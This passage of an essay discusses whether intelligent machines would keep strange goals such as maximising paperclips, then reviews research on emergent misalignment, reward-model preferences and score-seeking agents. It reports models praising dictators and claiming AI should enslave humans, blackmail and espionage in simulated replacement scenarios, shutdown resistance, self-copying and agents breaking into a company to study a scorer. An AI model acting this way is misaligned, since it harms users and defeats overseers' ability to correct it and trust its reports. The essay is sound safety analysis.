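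Even then, the goal would not be worthless in every mind that held it. If the creatures who are miserable when paperclips rust managed to fill a galaxy with them, a cosmopolitan would have some reason to be glad for the creatures' sake. The cosmopolitan would not have that reason if a machine without feelings had made the same paperclips, because there would be nobody to be glad for.

### Whether an intelligent machine would keep the goal

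Some writers think a very intelligent machine would give up such a foolish goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the fact that the word "paperclip" is vague. Programmers could not decide in advance whether every C-clamp or simulated paperclip counts as one, so a machine with even a moderately complex goal would have to learn what its goal was. It is hard to see how it could, because learning requires a standard of correctness, and if the machine corrected its goal by some further standard, that standard would seem to have been its final goal all along.

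Petersen replies that people seem to learn new final goals anyway. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we think he has improved and not merely changed. Petersen suggests the standard for improvement is coherence. The machine would adjust its beliefs and provisional goals until they fitted together as well as possible, treating all of them as open to revision.

Petersen then argues that the machine would find no sharp line between its own goals and other people's. Software can be copied and divided, so the machine that makes a plan may be linked to the machine that carries it out only by a shared goal. Its human designers are linked to it in a similar way, because they set it to work for their own purposes. To find out what its goal was, it would consider why they had wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals are connected to everybody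 else's, so it would end up trying to reconcile all of them. He thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The doubtful step is from learning the designers' purposes to adopting them. If evolution designed us for anything, it was to have descendants, yet people who understand this still use contraception. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He lists five points that he thinks Bostrom already accepts and adds one of his own. If the six were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% to give that figure.

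Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers specified the alloy, the shape and the permitted errors precisely enough, the machine would have nothing left to learn, and he says "we would still be in serious trouble". On his view, a machine might work back to human purposes from the ordinary word "paperclip", but not from an exact description of a piece of wire. So foolish goals would be most likely to survive where people had stated them completely.

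Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the usual argument about AI risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". As Häggström explains, a machine could turn the world into paperclips with only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal it has. But a superintelligence is supposed to surpass people in virtually every domain, including ethics. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go and which thinks of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why it would not also realise that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.

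Häggström answers that the machine could certainly consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, but might reject it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the thought is false when the number of wins stays the same. If it means something like less pleasure and more suffering, the machine can agree and carry on, because it cares about Go.

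He admits that this reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order, and he is sceptical about it but doesn't rule it out. He also concedes that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal such as maximising paperclips.

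If the Tall Order is true, a very intelligent machine would not keep a foolish goal, but it might still have a strange one. If hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, for example, the machine would have excellent reasons to turn us into hedonium. Häggström, drawing on comments by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, also considers whether reflection might lead intelligent minds to one of several stable goals. There would be more of these than the single goal an objective morality would prescribe, but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. We don't know whether maximising paperclips would be one of these stable goals.

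In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) tries to explain why living things have values. Organisms have to maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has given them ways to avoid fatal mistakes. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, because bitter berries are often poisonous. These mechanisms have built up in layers over billions of years, and Heylighen thinks organisms never combine them into a single score. If he is right, evolution would be very unlikely to produce a paperclip maximiser, because its ancestors would have needed to want food long before any of them could work out that eating led to more paperclips.

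Language models did not evolve in this way, and Heylighen thinks they have no drives of their own. He says they take their goals from their users and absorb human values from human writing, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He also thinks an intelligence without such values would face the frame problem. It would have far too many possibilities to consider and no sense of which were relevant, and no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function for it.

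That last argument seems to prove too much. No computer can examine every possible game of chess, but chess programs still pursue checkmate effectively by comparing the moves they have time to consider. A bounded paperclip maximiser could do the same. If it needed a sense of what was relevant, it could learn one from human writing, which contains plenty of information about steel. And if a machine takes its goals from its users, one of them might give it a very strange goal.

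*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, is more modest in that it accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not lead to human morality. But the essayist doubts that a machine which kept improving itself would keep paperclips as its goal. It would have to preserve a rough human concept of bent wire each time its understanding of physics changed radically. It would also have to resist changes that would make it more adaptable, while competing with machines without these constraints. The essayist expects machines that value intelligence for its own sake to win.

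The essayist uses human beings as an example of how intelligence changes a goal. An urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. A paperclip maximiser could value intelligence as a means and become just as clever, but the essayist thinks it would lose to rivals in the long run because it would always have to translate its discoveries back into facts about paperclips.

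The essay doesn't say how much translation would slow the maximiser down, so suppose the effect is small: the rival's resources grow continuously at 7% a year, and translation reduces the maximiser's growth rate by a thousandth, to 6.993%. If each starts with a kilogram of matter, after a thousand years each will have more than the mass of the Sun, and the rival will be only about 7% ahead. They would probably run out of nearby matter to compete for well before the gap became decisive. A larger slowdown would matter more, but a clever maximiser would try hard to reduce it.

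The essayist grants that a machine with a foolish goal might defeat all its rivals early on, but argues that it would still need a great deal of intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. This is true, but the machine could need intelligence for ever without wanting it for its own sake. One reader also doubted that the most intelligent agents would always win. Ants do very well, and vast numbers of simple machines that changed quickly might beat a few brilliant ones.

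The essayist says the paperclip maximiser is "not alien enough", because imagining gods with unlimited power and petty aims is a very human habit. The people who tell the story may have that habit. But the superintelligence in the essay would use the stars to become better at using stars, and unless it enjoyed being intelligent, it is hard to see why that aim would be less petty.

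## What trained systems have been found to pursue

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can't check whether its aims would be petty, grand or impossible to name. They can only study much weaker systems, by recording what a model writes or does, sometimes looking at its internal activity, and inferring what it seems to be aiming at. These methods don't reveal a settled final goal. A model may not have one, and if it does, further training or its own reflection might change it before the model became far more capable. The evidence can still show whether ordinary training tends to produce aims that people recognise, such as greed and vanity, or aims more like making squiggles.

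### What people expected

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that training will give machines a tangle of preferences that nobody chose. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the supplement, they predict that AIs will be "differently weird" from human beings. They imagine a machine that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it kept getting biology experiments wrong, it would want to fix the way it makes predictions, but it would still want giant cheesecakes, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal.

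An obvious objection to expecting alien goals is that today's models learn from human writing. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this makes human-like aims more likely, but they don't think it helps much, because caring about people in exactly the right way is such a narrow target. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, they argue that a model can predict people without resembling them, and compare it to an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. She doesn't get drunk in the process, and her predictions would get worse if she did.

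The actress analogy is a good reason not to assume that a model shares the feelings it describes. It is less useful for predicting what happens when developers train a model to play a single part all day, which is roughly how they make a chatbot. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone who expects the actress to become like her character needs to give a further argument.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith contrasts the training of language models with evolution. Evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. But language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are before developers begin to reward them for either, so these concepts could become part of what the models want. Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that the models'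 motives would look very strange if we understood them.

Carlsmith uses "human-like motives" to mean motives built from human concepts, whether or not any human has them. He says a paperclip maximiser would count, as long as it maximised paperclips as people understand them. The machine that bakes cheesecakes would count too. An alien motive, in his sense, would be built from a category people don't use, as a squiggle maximiser's might be.

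### Bad advice and world domination

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave a language model extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team selected, and 6% on 48 questions the team registered in advance.

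The answers were bad in a very familiar way. In *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*, the security expert Schneier (2025) quoted the team's summary, in which the model asserts that AI should enslave humans. One of his readers heard it in the voice of Bender, the robot in the cartoon *Futurama*.

Betley's team also trained a model on the same faulty code presented as material for a computer security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared. One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about who would write them. Someone who quietly hands out dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, but a security teacher probably isn't. A rival explanation is that some of the changes that help a model write bad code also happen to affect its answers to unrelated questions.

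*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the idea that harmful training brings out a bad character already present in the model. The paper identifies a few directions in a model's internal activity that were associated with different personas before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during harmful training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

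Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find out where such characters come from. They fine-tuned four freely available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and another language model graded them. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. After fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects, no model gave more than one such answer in 240.

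The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Harmful training had strengthened features that respond to sarcasm, manipulation and requests for an "evil" chatbot without rules. Strengthening one of these features by hand in a version of the largest model that had been fine-tuned only on good advice made 62% of its answers misaligned. A feature in another model produced the declaration "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

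Vetter and colleagues chose these features partly because their descriptions sounded sinister, so it isn't very surprising that the results did too. Most of the features that had changed the most seemed unrelated to good or bad conduct. But strengthening features picked at random from the same pool almost never produced coherent misaligned answers, so the sinister descriptions were a useful guide to what the features did.

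The researchers looked for the features' origins by feeding in a million web pages as a stand-in for training data that the developers had not disclosed. The pages that activated the features most strongly included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The villainous behaviour may have come from human stories, but something about the format or the language model's phrasing was needed to elicit it.

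The villainous character a model takes on after harmful training also varies. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but differed from question to question. A model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted how badly it would answer a given question afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, warns that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

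All these experiments measured what models wrote. A model that says it wants to rule the world hasn't tried to, and the one that Vetter and colleagues steered towards cruelty sometimes added that its plans were hypothetical. Yudkowsky and Soares could also say that the harmful training changed only the character the model plays, not the model itself. That may be true, but it makes their expectation hard to test, because kind and cruel answers would both be only the character's.

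*AI-Induced Psychosis* argues that chatbots have drawn users into psychosis while seeming to know better, and kept doing so even as developers tried hard to stop it. It concludes that AIs already steer in weird directions that no developer intended. But if the chatbots did this by agreeing with whatever their users believed, the direction was not so weird, since courtiers have told kings what they wanted to hear for thousands of years. The case is better evidence that developers can't control a model's aims than that those aims are alien to people.

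### Blackmail

Researchers at Anthropic put language models into simulated situations where their goals conflicted or something threatened their continued operation. Many leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that treating this behaviour as a sort of illness in the models is a mistake.

Sornette and colleagues start from the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people deal with one another in four basic ways: sharing, obeying rank, taking equal turns, and trading at a price. In their view, blackmail combines the coercion of rank with a price, since the blackmailer sells silence to somebody who can't refuse. They place it on a scale with ultimatums, unequal treaties and the contracts that monopolies impose. Human records are full of such bargains, and a model that has learned from those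 records will tend to reproduce the bargains when it has a hold over somebody and a lot at stake, even if it is cooperative the rest of the time. They conclude that dangerous behaviour does not require "radically alien objectives".

Their paper presents an argument rather than a new experiment, and it concerns methods more than aims. Blackmail is nearly always a means to something else. A paperclip maximiser that learned of a plan to replace it might blackmail the engineer responsible, and might well have learned how from the same human records. Its letter could look exactly like one from a model that feared death or was devoted to its employer. That the method looks human therefore tells us little about the final goal, if there is one.

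Carlsmith looked at a wider range of bad behaviour, including deception, resistance to shutdown and attempts by models to copy themselves elsewhere. He thinks most of it served recognisable aims, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or finishing the task. Some of it might have come from a desire for power or survival for its own sake. He had not seen an especially worrying case in which a model went rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, though he added that this could change fast.

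He also thinks that anyone who treats one hostile chatbot as evidence that machines have alien motives should treat the many chatbots that behave sensibly in new situations as evidence against it. This is fair as long as the good behaviour isn't a pretence, which is hard to establish from behaviour alone.

### What a reward model likes best

A reward model is a network that scores answers by how much people are expected to prefer them. Developers use the scores to train chatbots. The model is close to a utility function for text, so researchers can search for the text it scores highest instead of guessing what it rewards from a few answers.

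In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. The models built on Google's Gemma had about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 had about 128,000.

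A small Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE". It also ranked "hope" below "sonder", a word that a writer invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. A Llama-based model from the same developer gave its highest score to "freedom". Apart from "sonder", most of the highest-scoring answers were conventional and sentimental.

The lowest-scoring tokens were less uniform. In the Gemma-based model they were mostly slurs and words for violence, and in the Llama-based one mostly fragments of computer code. Both models also put some words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that this is because such words appear too often among the offensive answers that human judges had rejected. If so, what looks like human bigotry came from an attempt to prevent it.

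The highest-scoring answers became much stranger when they could be longer. There are too many combinations of tokens to test them all, so the researchers started with something like a row of x's and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score. In the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" alone had scored 4.56. With a double asterisk on each side, the usual code for bold type, it scored 9.05. That increase was more than six times the difference between the scores for "LOVE" and "miracle". When the question no longer asked for a single word, the search produced "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the worst thing ever?" ended with the claim that it was a famous response and had won.

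These strings are full of things people like in an answer, such as warmth, confidence and neat formatting, but nobody would think they were good answers. They are not human vices, and they aren't quite squiggles either. They fit a remark by Yudkowsky, which Carlsmith quotes, that training may get part of a utility function roughly right for familiar cases while the function's highest-scoring outcome is far from anything the builders hoped for.

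But a reward model doesn't act, and chatbots trained with one would rarely write such strings, partly because developers penalise them for straying too far from their usual way of writing. A thorough enough search might also find odd preferences in any judge. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a parent's beak, and the zoologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. Carlsmith points out that we don't know what a similar search on human beings would find, or how human the results would seem.

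Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people who had used a website to choose which of two things they ranked higher. The users, who were not a representative sample, had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 things. They ranked the universe first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. Five of the ten models ranked unconditional love first, another the sports bra, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

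The models' tastes had more in common with one another than with those of the website's users. The researchers measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the same order. The average τ between people and models was 0.29, so a typical model agreed with people on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The average between two models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

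*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced some of these tastes to the base model, the network that developers train on human preferences to make a reward model. Across 54 versions of the question, Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships and Llama-based models words about personal achievement. Of the ten highest-scoring answers in a Gemma-based model, an average of five concerned relationships and none achievement. In a Llama-based model the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. The same difference appeared in the base models, and much of it survived when the researchers trained new reward models on identical preferences, so developers were also passing on preferences they had not chosen.

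Reward models overrate some kinds of answer that any teacher would recognise. One way to use these models is to generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example in which a long answer full of mathematical steps scored at the 99.8th percentile, although it was wrong and ignored the formatting instructions. A student who handed it in might be bluffing, but the model that wrote it need not have been trying to impress anyone, since keeping the highest-scoring answer would by itself favour one that looked impressive.

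### Playing for points

If developers reward a machine for its score, it may come to pursue the score itself. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that July, and that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked.

It is hard to tell what an agent wants when it cares about its score. If developers reward an agent for writing programs that pass a set of tests, it might come to want working programs, passed tests, or a high number in the record of its results. All three aims lead to the same behaviour as long as only working programs pass and the record is accurate. An agent that rewrites the tests evidently doesn't want only working programs, and one that ignores the tests and alters the record evidently cares about the number.

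Even the number might be a means to something else, such as winning the developers' trust, as in Ngo's argument about squiggles. Similarly, people who steal exam questions usually want the qualification, and would see no point in high marks that nobody knew about.

An agent that did want a high score for its own sake would be more like a paperclip maximiser than any of the villains are. It would be trying to increase a quantity that people invented for their own convenience, after that quantity had stopped being useful to them. Yet calling its goal a "score" may overstate how well we understand it. Carlsmith mentions that AIs might care only about some alien version of reward, or about something that merely correlated with reward in training. "Score" would then be only an outsider's label for the goal, as "squiggle" is.

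### Which of these aims people can comprehend

The table applies the five tests of comprehension to the aims these systems seem to have. Better tools might change several of the entries.

| Apparent aim | State it? | Predict conduct? | Explain its origin? | See its point? | Share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villainy after harmful training | Only loosely | In outline | In part | Yes | Some people do |
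| Whatever a model's blackmail is for | Sometimes | In similar situations | In part | If it is survival or a task | Often, in the case of survival |
| A reward model's favourite text | Only as a network | Only by computing scores | In part | Love, yes; asterisks, no | No |
| A high score for its own sake | Yes, if "score" is the right word | Often | Probably from training | Doubtful | Some players of games, perhaps |

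Villainy is nearly the reverse of maximising paperclips. People can say what the paperclip maximiser is trying to make, but have trouble seeing what could be good about that goal. They can easily see what a tyrant might enjoy about being worshipped, but "be a villain" isn't a target that anyone could check. The villain might praise a dictator in one answer and give sensible advice in the next, so nobody could plan on its behalf as they could design a factory for the maximiser.

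The entries about origins are cautious because knowing how to turn a behaviour on and off is different from knowing why it is there. That caution may seem excessive, since researchers can make a model act like a villain with a few thousand examples and suppress the behaviour by blocking a few directions in the network, which nobody can do with a greedy person.

An aim that people understand, or even share, may be at least as dangerous as one they find alien. People would sympathise much more easily with a machine that wanted to be worshipped than with one that wanted asterisks, but the first would probably be more dangerous.

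### Whether a safe machine needs human motives

A machine's safety may not depend on how human its motives are. Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence that remade the world to suit slightly wrong goals might leave nothing people would value. But he wants to build a machine that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, rather than one people would trust with the universe. He thinks an instruction-following machine of this kind could have stranger motives and still be safe.

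He imagines one machine that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different property. The two behave equally honestly throughout training and testing, but honesty and schmonesty differ in some other cases. If honesty keeps the first machine from lying its way to power, schmonesty may well do the same for the second, because it only has to match honesty in the dangerous situations the machine actually meets. Two people can also disagree about what honesty requires in a far-fetched case, and we don't usually conclude that one of them is dangerous.

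Carlsmith hopes a machine could use honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest plans and choosing among the rest on other grounds, without searching for the most honest plan possible. He compares this to recognising cats. An image classifier can identify nearly every new photograph of a cat, even though it works differently from a human eye and a specially designed picture can fool it. Drawing the most cat-like image possible would require a more accurate concept of a cat than recognising one does.

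Reward models offer some support for this distinction. Nine of the ten that Christian and colleagues studied came from the top twenty on a leading benchmark, so they were presumably fairly good at judging ordinary answers. Problems appeared when somebody searched for the highest-scoring answer.

A filter can have the same problem if a machine searches for ways past it. Somebody found the bad mathematical answer by generating many answers and keeping the one that scored best. A machine that aimed to make money but would not lie might consider thousands of plans and find one that misled everybody without a false statement. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. He pairs it with the problem of giving honesty the right weight, since a machine that gave it too little would lie when enough was at stake, and one that gave it too much might be too cautious to be useful.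 Both problems would remain even if the machine had a perfectly human idea of honesty.

Foreign motives would also add to the danger by making it harder to predict how the machine's concepts applied to a new situation. One of its strange drives might also be a long-term ambition, which would give it a reason to deceive its developers. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to manage these risks in machines of moderate ability by restricting what the machines can do and testing them thoroughly. He would then use those machines to look for a better way of building more powerful ones. He calls relying on strange, poorly understood drives in a superintelligence extremely scary.

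Thorough testing can still miss the cases that matter. Someone who had tried every single token on the small Gemma-based reward model would have found "love", "wonder" and "hope" ranked near the top, and would have had little reason to suspect how the model scored asterisks.
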